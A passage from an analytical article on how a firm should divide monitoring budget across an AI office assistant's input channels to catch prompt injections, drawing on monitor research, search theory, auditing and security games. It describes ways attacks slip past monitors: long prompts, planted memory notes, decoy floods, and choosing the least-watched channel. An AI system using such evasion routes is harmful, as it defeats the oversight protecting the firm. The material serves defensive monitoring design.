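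The researchers put the cost at roughly a fiftieth of running Flash on everything. If all prompts cost the same to check, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much. The two figures may describe different settings, or the prompts that Flash read may have been shorter than average. Some of the test prompts were close to a million tokens long, so a few of them could account for most of the cost. To predict its costs, a firm therefore needs to know the share of its tokens that the cheap monitor flags, as well as the share of its messages.

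The lower error score doesn't necessarily mean fewer missed attacks, because the score weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, and the error bars for most settings overlap. On attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, Flash alone missed 21% and the chosen probe alone missed 42%. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

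*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger saving. The probes flag conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. A probe needs about a million times less computing than a language-model monitor of similar accuracy, but only if getting the activations takes no extra computing. That is true for whoever runs the model, but a firm that rents its model usually can't read the activations at all.

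The million-fold figure also compares a probe alone with a language model alone. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Combining a probe with a stronger monitor saved far less compute, typically a factor of two or three for the same accuracy. For example, running a small trained language model on the 40% of conversations where the probe was least certain did as well as running it on all of them.

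Their cascade sends the strong monitor the conversations whose scores are closest to the median. This works in their tests because half the conversations are high-stakes, so the median is near the boundary between those and the rest. The office assistant receives 28 attacks in 150,000 messages, so its median message is almost certainly harmless, and the same rule would waste nearly all of the strong monitor's checks.

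A cascade can also save money but make the results worse. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on records of coding agents, some of which did something harmful partway through. Its cascade starts with 847 fixed rules, which cost nothing to run and settle 74.2% of steps. A language-model judge reads the rest.

| Monitor | Cost per 1,000 steps | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
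|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | $0 | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Judge on every step | $0.30 | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| Rules, then judge | $0.077 | 75.9% | 44.4% |

The cascade saved 74% compared with running the judge on every step, but it caught fewer harmful runs than either monitor alone. The rules can flag or clear a step on their own, so the judge never reviews their confident mistakes.

The average run has about 13 steps, so the cascade saves less than a third of a cent per run. It also wrongly flags another 39% of harmless runs. At the office assistant's price of $5 per human review, those extra flags would cost nearly $2 per harmless run.

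These percentages come from only 108 harmful and 108 harmless runs. On a larger set, the judge flagged 36.4% of harmless runs and the cascade 25.8%, reversing their order. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because they had used the larger one's templates to develop the rules. Still, such a large change is a good reason for a firm to measure false alarms on its own traffic before choosing a cascade.

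An evaluation of a cascade should also compare it with a single monitor at a well-chosen threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that checks every prompt and adds a review of the model's answer in borderline cases. The extra review blocked 13 answers, six of them to safe prompts. At the settings tested, the combination wasn't better than a single threshold on both safety and usefulness.

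### Setting a threshold for each channel

A single threshold for all four channels would ignore the differences in damage. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a rule for agents that can either act alone or hand a decision to a person. The agent should hand it over when

chance of a mistake > cost of handing over ÷ cost of a mistake

If asking a person costs $1 and a mistake costs $100, the agent should ask whenever it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong.

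The same reasoning applies to a strong check. Suppose the firm can afford to check any flagged message whose expected harm is at least 0.001 units. Dividing that figure by the damage from a missed attack gives a cut-off for each channel:

| Channel | Damage per missed attack | Check when the chance of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| User input | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 1 in 4,000 |
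| Memory writes | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Peer messages | 5 | 1 in 5,000 |

A note in memory deserves a strong check at a tenth of the suspicion that would justify one for a user's request.

A monitor's scores are rarely accurate probabilities. *Act or Escalate?* proves that a constant bias in the estimates shifts the effective threshold by the same amount and raises the expected loss. The threshold for memory writes is 0.01%, so a bias of 0.1 percentage points would be ten times the threshold.

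Setting the cut-off by counting messages is more practical. The firm can run the cheap monitor on a week of ordinary messages from one channel, rank them by score, and choose the cut-off that sends as many messages to the strong monitor as the budget allows. It can then add test attacks suited to that channel and count how many score above the cut-off. Repeating this for each channel avoids assuming that a score of 0.8 on an email means the same as 0.8 on a note.

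That assumption can fail badly. *Parallax* (2026) describes a classifier trained on the text of prompt injections and then used to judge an agent's actions. When the classifier checked every kind of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate ones. The classifier caused 14 of those blocks, on actions such as sending email and writing files. No threshold could have prevented these errors, because the classifier gave each one its highest possible confidence. When those kinds of action went straight to a language model instead, the system blocked none of the 50. The true rate of wrongful blocks is probably not zero, because the other four of the 18 blocks came from the language model, whose verdicts varied between runs.

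Retraining the cheap monitor on a channel's own messages may work better than moving its threshold. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes noticeably by adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the kind of conversation they wanted to monitor.

The firm also has to decide how far to lower the thresholds. Suppose that flagging 25% of messages instead of 5% would raise the cheap monitor's detection rate from 50% to 75%. The strong monitor's 37,500 daily checks would then all go to flagged messages. It would catch the original 14 attacks and 80% of the seven newly flagged ones, nearly 20 in total. Flagging only 5% and using the other 30,000 checks on randomly chosen unflagged messages would catch about 16.

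Lower thresholds do better here because the invented scores are still informative below the old threshold. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) studies when this is true in cascades of language models that answer questions. Its formula splits the advantage of choosing items by score over choosing them at random into one part for the cheap model and another for the stronger ones. A score that reliably identifies the cheap model's mistakes helps little if the stronger models make the same mistakes.

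But with the lower threshold and no random reads, the remaining seven attacks can't reach the strong monitor, and the firm learns nothing about what they look like. The running example keeps the 5% threshold and uses the 30,000 spare checks for random reads of unflagged messages. This is cautious because it assumes that scores below the threshold carry no information.

### Combining monitors that make different mistakes

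Whether it helps to have monitors with different weaknesses depends on how the firm combines their verdicts. Suppose two monitors each catch 80% of attacks and wrongly flag 5% of harmless messages:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors must flag | Catches 64%, 0.25% false positives | Catches 80%, 5% false positives |
| Either flag is enough | Catches 96%, 9.75% false positives | Catches 80%, 5% false positives |

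If the strong monitor only checks what the cheap one flags, an attack is caught only when both flag it. When their mistakes are independent, this removes most false alarms but also misses more attacks. A firm can make up for the missed attacks by lowering both thresholds, because it can tolerate more false alarms than the pair now produces. If the two monitors make identical mistakes, the second adds nothing, whether an alarm requires both flags or just one.

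Using monitors with different weaknesses helps most when the strong one reads messages that the cheap one didn't flag. The office assistant's strong monitor catches 80% of the attacks that the cheap one misses when it reads them, so 30,000 random reads a day find just over two attacks. If it shared most of the cheap monitor's weaknesses and caught only 20% of those attacks, the same number of reads would find about one every two days.

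Averaging the two monitors' scores is a compromise between the two rules, since a very high score from one monitor can outweigh a moderately low score from the other. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts. Averaging a probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than averaging two text classifiers, even though the second pair cost more to run. The probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than the two classifiers' scores, which makes sense because the probe reads the protected model's activations while both classifiers read the text.

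The researchers chose each pair's weights using the same attacks they scored it on, so the gains may be somewhat inflated. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the classifier, and the version for real traffic uses nearly equal weights, with the probe's score counting for 55% of the final result when it sends an exchange to the classifier.

McKenzie and colleagues similarly found that adding a language model to their probe improved the results, even when the model alone was less accurate than the probe. A firm choosing a second monitor should therefore test each candidate together with the first monitor, because the candidate with the best individual score may not improve the combined results the most.

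A second monitor with different weaknesses doesn't help if it rarely gets to correct the first. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, built a cascade of fixed rules, then a lightweight classifier based mainly on word frequencies, then a small neural network. On familiar jailbreaks, only 23% of the mistakes made by a word-frequency classifier and the neural network overlapped. Yet the cascade scored 0.911 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are real. The lightweight classifier alone scored 0.968 and the neural network alone 0.960. Adding the fixed rules had already lowered the score to 0.909, and the neural network had little chance to raise it because only 1.9% of prompts reached it.

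### Attacks the cheap monitor cannot see

A cascade handles uncertainty well because doubtful messages go to the stronger monitor, but it fails when the cheap monitor is confident and wrong. Majhi and colleagues tested this by training on jailbreaks from four collections and testing on five others. The rules and the cheap classifier together passed 2,307 of the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks (72%) as harmless. The classifier gives almost no weight to words absent from its training data, so a new kind of attack gets a low score instead of an uncertain one.

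The full cascade sent a fifth of the prompts to the neural network and recovered 397 of those 2,307 attacks. The paper describes all 2,307 as classified confidently enough to bypass the neural network, but the 397 must have reached it, so the cascade missed closer to 60% of all attacks. When run on every prompt, the neural network caught 97.5% of attacks but wrongly flagged about 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test. Its F1 score was still high, at 0.981, because 97% of the prompts were attacks.

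Sending more borderline cases to the neural network helped somewhat. The cascade sends a prompt to the network if its score is within a set distance of 0.5. Widening that distance from 0.05 to 0.15 raised F1 on unfamiliar attacks from 0.478 to 0.573 and made almost no difference on familiar ones. A firm that tuned this setting on familiar attacks would therefore see no reason to widen the range.

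Cheap monitors can also miss an attack because the prompt is long. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones, because a few harmful lines barely change the average of a very long text. The probe they chose uses the highest score from any short stretch of text, and it missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts. An office assistant that reads long contracts would need a cheap monitor of this kind, since improving the strong monitor wouldn't help with contracts that the cheap one doesn't pass on.

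Cheap monitors are also likely to miss many attacks on memory. Dash and colleagues found that prompt-injection detectors do much worse on planted notes that read like ordinary facts. If the assistant's cheap monitor caught only 20% of attacks on memory instead of 50%, the cascade could catch no more than 20% of them.

One remedy is to send certain messages to the strong monitor regardless of their score. The firm might do this for every note that mentions a bank account or a payment rule. At 500 such notes a day, this would use less than 2% of the spare checks. It protects against dangers the firm can anticipate.

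To catch attacks it can't anticipate, the firm needs random audits, in which the strong monitor reads randomly chosen messages. If the audits cover 21% of unflagged messages and the strong monitor catches 80% of the attacks it reads, any attack the cheap monitor misses still has about a 17% chance of detection, regardless of the score the cheap monitor gave it. Random audits also let the firm estimate what the cheap monitor misses.

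### Floods of flags

The cost formula assumes that the flagged share stays the same from day to day. In *StepShield*, that share barely changed with the number of harmful runs: the judge read 25.1% of steps when 1% of runs were harmful and 26.9% when 20% were. A sudden rise in flags is therefore more likely to come from a change in harmless traffic, such as a supplier adding a security warning to the bottom of every email.

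An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose, using messages that contain no attack. McKenzie and colleagues found that the word "emergency" led their probe to class a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes. Anyone who discovers which words trigger a monitor can put them in harmless messages as decoys.

Suppose a thief sends the office assistant 30,000 decoy emails in a day. The strong monitor would have to check 37,500 flagged messages, which is its entire capacity. It could no longer read a random sample of unflagged messages, so detection would fall from about 58% to 50%. With 60,000 decoys, the strong monitor could read only 56% of the 67,500 flagged messages. If the rest went through unread, detection would fall to about 28%.

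The firm could hold unread messages instead of letting them through. No flagged attack would then reach the assistant unchecked, but thousands of legitimate messages would be stuck in the queue with the decoys. Holding is probably right for a message that could lead to a payment but too disruptive for a calendar update.

Separate limits for each channel would contain the damage from a flood of email. The other three channels produce about 2,500 flags a day, so reserving that many checks for them would keep the flood from affecting them. The firm can reserve some checks for random audits in the same way. It can also check exact copies of a message only once, provided they arrive in the same context. Near-copies need their own checks, because an attacker could change a single account number in one of them.

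## Dividing the budget when the pattern of attacks is known

Once the strong monitor has read every flagged message, the firm has 30,000 checks a day left for random reads. So far it has spread these evenly, covering about a fifth of each channel. It can divide them better by using its estimates of how many attacks each channel carries and how much damage they do.

The simplest form of the method assumes that attackers don't react to monitoring. This assumption is reasonable for a thief who sends the same email to thousands of firms and doesn't know which messages this firm checks. It also suits honest mistakes, such as an employee pasting in the wrong account number.

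### The value of one more check

Suppose the strong monitor reads one more tool output, chosen at random. Of the 100,000 that arrive each day, 20 are attacks, so the chance that this one is an attack is 1 in 5,000. A missed attack in this channel does 4 units of damage on average. The extra read helps only if the cheap monitor missed the attack (50%) and the strong one catches it (80%), so it adds 40 percentage points to the chance of detection. Multiplying these together gives the value of the check:

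damage prevented per check = attacks × damage per missed attack × added detection ÷ messages in the channel

For tool outputs, this is 20 × 4 × 0.4 ÷ 100,000, or 0.00032 units. The figures are easier to compare per 1,000 checks:

| Channel | Attacks × damage | Messages a day | Damage prevented per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory writes | 10 | 10,000 | 0.40 |
| Tool outputs | 80 | 100,000 | 0.32 |
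| Peer messages | 10 | 20,000 | 0.20 |
| User input | 5 | 20,000 | 0.10 |

The firm should use each check on the channel with the highest figure among those that still have unread messages. It therefore reads all 10,000 memory writes and uses the other 20,000 checks to read a fifth of the tool outputs. Peer messages and user input get no random reads, though the strong monitor still reads any that the cheap one flags. The memory checks prevent 4.0 units of damage a day and the tool-output checks prevent 6.4, so the daily loss falls from 52.5 units to 42.1.

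No other division does better on these estimates. Moving 1,000 checks from tool outputs to peer messages, for example, would give up 0.32 units and gain 0.20. Some plausible alternatives do noticeably worse:

| How the firm divides 30,000 checks | Daily loss |
|---|---|
| 7,500 checks in each channel | 44.9 |
| 20% of each channel | 44.1 |
| In proportion to each channel's total harm | 43.3 |
| All on tool outputs | 42.9 |
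| All memory writes, then tool outputs | 42.1 |

Dividing the budget in proportion to each channel's total harm is probably the most tempting mistake, because the value of a check depends on the harm per message. Tool outputs account for 80 of the 105 units of daily harm, but there are so many of them that checking one prevents less harm than checking a memory write. Memory writes and peer messages account for the same total harm, but checking a memory write prevents twice as much harm as checking a peer message because there are half as many memory writes.

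The best division saves 2 units a day compared with even coverage. To save as much with even coverage, the firm would need about 7,100 more checks a day, costing roughly $710.

The firm can use the same figures to decide how large the budget should be. Another 1,000 checks would go to tool outputs and prevent 0.32 units of harm. They would cost $100, plus about $50 for people to review the probable ten false alarms. The firm is therefore paying about $470 to prevent one unit of harm. If a unit of harm costs it less than that, it is already checking too many tool outputs.

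When some messages cost more to read than others, the firm should compare the damage prevented per dollar instead of per check. If tool outputs were long enough to cost twice as much to read as other messages, $100 spent on them would prevent only 0.16 units of damage. Peer messages would then rank second, so the firm should read all the memory writes first and spend the rest of its money on peer messages.

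### Reading the riskiest messages first

Random reads within a channel all have the same expected value, so the firm finishes one channel before starting the next. This no longer holds if the firm can tell which unread messages are riskier. A cheap monitor's scores may help identify them even below the threshold for a flag, and so may simple facts, such as whether an email comes from a new sender.

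Suppose the firm can pick out a riskiest tenth of each channel that contains 40% of the attacks the cheap monitor missed. A check on that tenth is worth four times the channel's average, and a check on the rest is worth two-thirds of it:

| Channel | Per 1,000 checks, riskiest tenth | Per 1,000 checks, the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Memory writes | 1.60 | 0.27 |
| Tool outputs | 1.28 | 0.21 |
| Peer messages | 0.80 | 0.13 |
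| User input | 0.40 | 0.07 |

The firm should now read the riskiest tenth of all four channels, which takes 15,000 checks. The remaining memory writes take another 9,000, and the last 6,000 go to other tool outputs. The daily loss falls to 32.0 units.

Most of that improvement comes from ranking the messages. If the firm read the riskiest fifth of every channel, its daily loss would be 32.9 units, compared with 44.1 if it chose a fifth at random. A firm with limited time for this problem should probably work on ranking messages within each channel before it refines how it divides the budget between channels.

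Real risk scores decline gradually instead of in two steps, so each further check in a channel prevents a little less damage than the one before (diminishing returns). The best division equalises the marginal returns, meaning the damage that the next check would prevent in each channel. If the next check on peer messages would prevent more damage than the last one on tool outputs did, the firm should move a check from tool outputs to peer messages, and keep going until no such move helps. There are two exceptions. A channel that the firm already reads in full can't take more checks, and a channel should get none if checking even its riskiest message would prevent less damage than the last check elsewhere.

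### Koopman's search problem

This rule has a long history in naval search. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) traces the field to the Second World War, when the mathematician Bernard Koopman and colleagues worked on hunting submarines for the US Navy. *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (Koopman, 1953) posed the general problem of dividing limited effort between two related tasks. *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957) used different methods to rework the wartime results on searching.

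Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives the simplest case. A ship is looking for an object that doesn't move and lies in one of two areas of sea. The ship's path is partly random, so it sometimes crosses water it has already searched. Its effort in an area is

coverage factor = width of the strip it can search × distance travelled ÷ size of the area

Engler calculates the chance of success by dividing the path into many short segments, with the ship having the same small chance of detecting the object on each. The search fails only if the ship misses the object on every segment. As the segments get shorter, the chance of this approaches e^(−c), where c is the coverage factor. A ship with a coverage factor of 1 has swept a total area equal to the whole region, but it has only a 63% chance of finding an object there because of the overlaps. Doubling the effort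 raises this to 86%.

With two areas, the overall chance of success is

p₁ × (1 − e^(−c₁)) + p₂ × (1 − e^(−c₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the object is in each area. The value of a little more effort in an area is proportional to (p ÷ size of the area) × e^(−c), which falls as the search goes on. Koopman's solution is to put all the effort into the area where this value is higher until it drops to the starting value of the other area. Only then should the ship divide its time.

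For example, suppose the two areas are the same size and the object has an 80% chance of being in the first. Effort there starts out four times as valuable as effort in the second, so the ship should search only the first area until e^(−c) falls to a quarter, at a coverage factor of about 1.39. By then it would have found an object in the first area 75% of the time. If it has found nothing, the object is equally likely to be in either area, and the ship should split the rest of its effort evenly. Engler points out that the ship gains nothing by waiting to see whether the first stage fails before planning the second, because the best plan for the whole search already has the right split.

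The same reasoning works for any number of areas, some of which may get no effort. In the general method Richardson describes, the planner sets a minimum return per unit of effort, searches each place until more effort there would return less than that, and adjusts the minimum until the total effort matches the budget. If the object's likely position follows a bell curve around one point, the best search covers a disk centred there, widening it as more effort becomes available and searching the centre repeatedly. Searchers used these principles to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and for the American submarine *Scorpion* in 1968.

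In Koopman's search problem, returns diminish because the ship covers the same water twice. The office assistant's strong monitor doesn't need to read a message twice, so its returns diminish only when it reads the riskiest messages first, and they may follow a different curve. De Guenin extended Koopman's work to cases with different curves in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961). Engler mentions oil exploration as one use.

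Koopman's basic model also takes the starting probabilities as given. In 1986, Richardson still listed building these probabilities from conflicting expert opinions as one of the problems that needed better methods. A firm whose security and finance teams disagree about the damage from a poisoned memory has the same problem.

### How auditors decide how much to check

Financial auditors can rarely examine every transaction either, but they start from the risk they will accept and work out how much checking it requires. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for this work. PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts containing a material misstatement, which is an error or fraud large enough to matter. Auditors often break it down like this:

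audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance of a material misstatement before considering any of the company's safeguards. Control risk is the chance that those safeguards fail to prevent or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests then miss it.

Suppose a company estimates the value of its unsold stock, and the auditor puts the inherent risk at 40% and the control risk at 25%. The chance that a material misstatement has survived the company's safeguards is 40% × 25%, or 10%. If the auditor will tolerate an audit risk of 2%, detection risk can be no higher than 20%, which means the tests may miss at most one such misstatement in five. If the safeguards were twice as likely to fail, the limit would drop to 10% and the auditor would have to test more.

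PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, splits detection risk into two factors. The first is the chance that broad tests, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's, miss a misstatement. The second is the chance that a sample of individual items also misses it. In one example, the auditor accepts a 5% audit risk and assumes a 100% inherent risk. If the company's safeguards miss half of misstatements and the broad tests miss 30%, the auditor can accept a 33% chance that the sample misses a misstatement. With no help from the safeguards or broad tests, the acceptable chance falls to 5%. PCAOB cautions that the formula leaves out some factors and that the inputs depend on the auditor's judgement.

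The office assistant's firm could do the same calculation in units of harm. Tool outputs carry 80 units a day, and the cheap monitor misses half, leaving 40. If the firm will accept 20, the strong monitor must catch half of the remaining harm. Since it catches 80% of the attacks it reads, it would have to read 62.5% of all tool outputs, or 62,500 a day, which is more than twice the spare budget. If the firm will accept only 4 units, no budget is large enough, because the strong monitor would leave 8 units even if it read everything. The marginal-return rule shows how to divide a given budget but not whether that budget is adequate, so a firm should do both calculations.

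The sampling formula assumes a negligible risk that an auditor examines a misstatement and fails to recognise it. That assumption would be a poor one for a monitor that misses a fifth of the attacks it reads.

The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one large enough to cause a material misstatement by itself. They sample from the rest, often after sorting it into groups of similar items. The earlier suggestion to send every note about bank details to the strong monitor follows the same principle.

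The sample also has to come from somewhere the problem could show up. An auditor won't find unrecorded debts by sampling the recorded ones, so the PCAOB suggests looking at later payments. Similarly, a firm that has overlooked a channel can't find attacks there by reading more of the channels on its list, but checking the assistant's payments might reveal them.

### How a tax authority chooses returns

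The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits few returns and concentrates on people with high incomes. *Compliance presence*, part of the agency's annual data book, reports that the IRS closed 497,621 audits in the 2025 fiscal year and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax. For the 2021 tax year, it audited 6.6% of individuals with incomes of $10 million or more, 3.9% of those with incomes between $5 million and $10 million, and 0.9% of those with incomes between $1 million and $5 million.

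The IRS considers more than expected revenue when it chooses which returns to examine. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report from the Treasury's inspector general for tax, describes the official policy, whose main aim is to encourage people to comply voluntarily. To that end, the IRS should select enough returns from every class of taxpayer to be fair, use statistics on the probability of substantial error, and use its staff efficiently.

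One of the IRS's measures of success is the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without any change to the return. A high rate suggests the IRS is spending time on people who paid what they owed. But a $100 correction and a $1 million correction count the same, so the rate is a poor guide to the value of each audit. A firm that judged its monitoring only by the share of checks that found an attack would make a similar mistake.

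Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, measured that value directly. They studied about 710,000 in-person audits of returns for 2010 to 2014 and counted overhead as well as auditors' time. The average audit cost $6,418 and brought in $2.17 for each dollar spent. The return rose steeply with income:

| Taxpayer's income | Average revenue per dollar of cost | Revenue per dollar from additional audits |
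|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $0.96 | $1.31 |
| Top 1% | $4.25 | $5.82 |
| Top 0.1% | $6.29 | $8.62 |

Audits of the top 0.1% cost about three times as much as those of the bottom half but raised about 19 times as much revenue.

The last column is the one that matters for dividing a budget, because average returns can be a bad guide. If the IRS already audited the most promising returns first, additional audits would bring in less than the average. To test this, Boning and colleagues used a period in which the audit rate fell by 40%, from 0.92% of returns to 0.56%. Had the IRS dropped its least productive audits, the average revenue from the rest should have risen. It barely changed, going from 11.0 to 11.2 times auditors' direct wages, so the audits the IRS gave up were apparently about as productive as those it kept. The table shows a higher return for additional audits than for the average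 audit because roughly 27% of the costs don't grow with the number of audits.

Using audits that the IRS had assigned at random, the researchers also found that audited taxpayers paid more for at least 14 years afterwards. The extra payments were worth 3.2 times the revenue from the audit itself. With these included, another dollar spent on auditing the bottom half brings in just over $5, compared with nearly $13 for people between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

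Under the marginal-return rule, the IRS should move audits towards higher incomes until the marginal return is the same at every income level. The IRS can legitimately stop short of that because it has a duty to treat all classes of taxpayer fairly, but a firm has no such duty when it divides monitoring across input channels.

### What carries over to agent channels

The difference between average and marginal returns also applies here. Attacks are far rarer among the office assistant's unflagged messages than among its flagged ones, so a firm that averaged over both would greatly overestimate the chance that its next random check of an unflagged message finds an attack.

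Tax authorities also correct for what their own examiners miss, and a firm should do the same when it counts attacks. GAO's *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the US Congress's audit agency, says the IRS first estimated the unpaid tax on sole proprietors' income at $34 billion. After a statistical adjustment for errors examiners had missed, the estimate was $80 billion. Officials acknowledged that the adjustment could be too high or too low.

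Deterrence is less applicable to monitoring an AI agent than to tax audits. A taxpayer can be identified and files again the next year, while the author of a malicious email may be anonymous and lose nothing when a monitor catches it. Employees are an exception, because the firm can identify and discipline them. If catching one malicious request deterred later ones as strongly as tax audits seem to deter later evasion, checks on user input would prevent 0.42 units per 1,000 instead of 0.10, and user input would move from last place to first. There's no evidence that the effect would be close to that large, but leaving deterrence out probably undervalues checks on employees.

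Timing also differs, because the IRS can audit a return long after someone files it and still collect the money. A strong check on the office assistant's messages has its full value in the formula only if the assistant waits for the result or the firm can still undo the harm.

### Changing one estimate

Because the damage figures are so uncertain, the firm should find out how much the answer depends on them. Doubling or halving the damage for one channel at a time gives eight cases. In four of them, the best division stays the same. These are the other four:

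| Changed estimate of damage | Best use of the 30,000 checks | Daily loss with that division | Daily loss if the firm keeps its original division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, from 10 to 5 | All on tool outputs | 40.4 | 41.6 |
| Tool outputs, from 4 to 8 | All on tool outputs | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| Tool outputs, from 4 to 2 | All memory writes and all peer messages | 24.5 | 25.3 |
| Peer messages, from 5 to 10 | All memory writes and all peer messages | 45.5 | 47.1 |

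The best division is very sensitive to the estimates. If damage per missed attack on memory were 7.9 units instead of 10, memory would go from full coverage to no random reads. Errors in the number of attacks or the detection rate have the same effect, because the formula multiplies all three. Memory attacks are often hard to recognise, so the strong monitor might catch only 40%, rather than 80%, of those the cheap one misses. That alone would reduce the value of a memory check to 0.20 units per 1,000 and leave memory with no random reads.

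The daily loss is much less sensitive to errors in the estimates. If the firm kept its original division in these four cases, it would lose only 0.8 to 2.4 units a day more than necessary, and it would still lose less than with even coverage. This is because the division changes most easily when two channels have similar returns, and then it matters little which one gets the checks. Small errors in the estimates are therefore no reason to abandon the rule.

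Larger errors are plausible, though. If the firm switched to a model that obeyed a quarter as many attacks in tool outputs, a check there would be worth only 0.08 units per 1,000, less than a check on user input. Until someone updated the table, two-thirds of the spare budget would be in the channel where checks are worth the least.

### Channels with no strong checks

Under this rule, the firm randomly reads none of the 40,000 user inputs and peer messages it receives each day. That is the right choice if the firm's estimates are accurate, but without random reads, the estimates are hard to correct if they are wrong.

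Suppose the purchasing department's agent begins passing on a new kind of false instruction that the cheap monitor doesn't recognise. Twenty arrive each day, and each does 5 units of damage. That adds 100 units a day, more than twice the loss the firm expects from all four channels together. Neither monitor would catch any of them, because the cheap monitor doesn't flag them and the strong monitor doesn't read unflagged messages in this channel. The firm would still estimate two attacks a day among its peer messages, and the rule would still assign the channel no checks.

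Reading 1,000 peer messages a day at random would cover 5% of the channel. If the strong monitor caught 80% of the new attacks it read, it would have a 56% chance of finding at least one on the first day and a 91% chance within three days. Moving 1,000 checks from tool outputs to peer messages and another 1,000 to user input would help protect against a bad estimate, and would raise the expected daily loss by only 0.34 units, from 42.1 to about 42.4.

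Auditors and tax authorities take similar precautions. The PCAOB says that when auditors sample, every item in the group should have a chance of selection. According to GAO, the IRS runs a separate research programme. For the 2021 tax year, it drew 1,500 returns by a random method that could select any individual return, and chose another 2,500 because they seemed likely to produce a large change in tax. The programme audited about 45,000 returns for 2001, and officials acknowledge that the smaller sample makes their estimates less certain.

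Cutting ordinary audits can also weaken the models that choose which returns to audit. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), IRS officials warn that with fewer audit results, the agency may be unable to train new models reliably or retrain old ones when tax laws change and people respond in new ways. A firm that stops monitoring a channel loses the same kind of evidence, and attackers who notice have a reason to use that channel.

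## Dividing the budget when attackers seek the least-watched channel

The division in the previous section gives peer messages and user input no random reads. It is the best use of the 30,000 spare checks as long as attackers keep to their habits. An adaptive attacker who learns about it can choose the channel where an attack does the most damage on average. That average, the channel's yield, depends on how often an attack gets past both monitors:

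yield = damage per missed attack × (0.5 − 0.4 × coverage)

As before, the cheap monitor catches half of all attacks, and the strong monitor would catch another 40% of all attacks at full coverage. Coverage here includes only random reads.

| Channel | Damage per missed attack | Coverage | Yield per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer messages | 5 | 0% | 2.50 |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 20% | 1.68 |
| Memory writes | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
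| User input | 1 | 0% | 0.50 |

A thief who knew these figures would use peer messages. If all 28 daily attacks moved there, the firm would lose 70 units a day instead of 42.1. It would lose more if it spread its monitoring evenly and read a random fifth of every channel. An attack on memory would then yield 4.2 units, and with 28 of them the firm would lose about 118 units a day.

### Making the best channel less attractive

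The firm can lower the attacker's best yield by taking checks from channels that attackers have less reason to use and adding them to peer messages. Each move lowers the yield of peer messages and raises the yield of the channel that lost the check. The firm should stop when every channel worth attacking has the same yield. After that, moving another check between them would raise one channel's yield above the rest, and the attacker would use that channel.

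To find this division, start with no random reads and always spend the next checks on whichever channel has the highest yield:

| Step | Memory | Peer messages | Tool outputs | Checks used | Attacker's best yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random reads | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5.00 |
| Lower memory to the level of peer messages | 62.5% | 0% | 0% | 6,250 | 2.50 |
| Lower both to the level of tool outputs | 75% | 25% | 0% | 12,500 | 2.00 |
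| Lower all three until the checks run out | 81% | 37% | 15% | 30,000 | 1.77 |

In the last step, lowering all three yields by 0.1 takes 250 more checks on memory, 1,000 on peer messages and 6,250 on tool outputs, or 7,500 in total. The firm has 17,500 checks left, enough to lower each yield by about 0.23. User input gets no random reads because an attack there yields only 0.5 units even without them.

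With this division, the firm loses 43.1 units a day instead of 42.1 if the original pattern of attacks continues. But if every attacker switches to the best available channel, it loses about 49 units a day instead of 70.

On these figures, the new division costs the firm less overall if more than about 5% of attacks, or between one and two a day, come from attackers who adapt by picking the best channel.

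### Stackelberg security games

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with too few guards for all its targets moves first by committing to a probability of guarding each one. The attacker observes those probabilities, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and strikes the target with the highest expected gain.

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives example payoffs for an attack on one target. If the target is unguarded, the attacker gains 30 and the defender loses 20. If it is guarded, the attacker loses 10 and the defender gains 5. If the defender guards the target half the time, the attacker can expect to gain 10 and the defender to lose 7.5.

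Their ORIGAMI algorithm (the name stands for "Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference") finds the best probabilities by the same steps as the table above. It ranks targets by what the attacker would gain if they were unguarded, starts with the most attractive, and adds the others one at a time. After each addition, it raises the coverage of the targets already in the group until the attacker has no preference among them:

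coverage = (gain if unguarded − common value) ÷ (gain if unguarded − gain if guarded)

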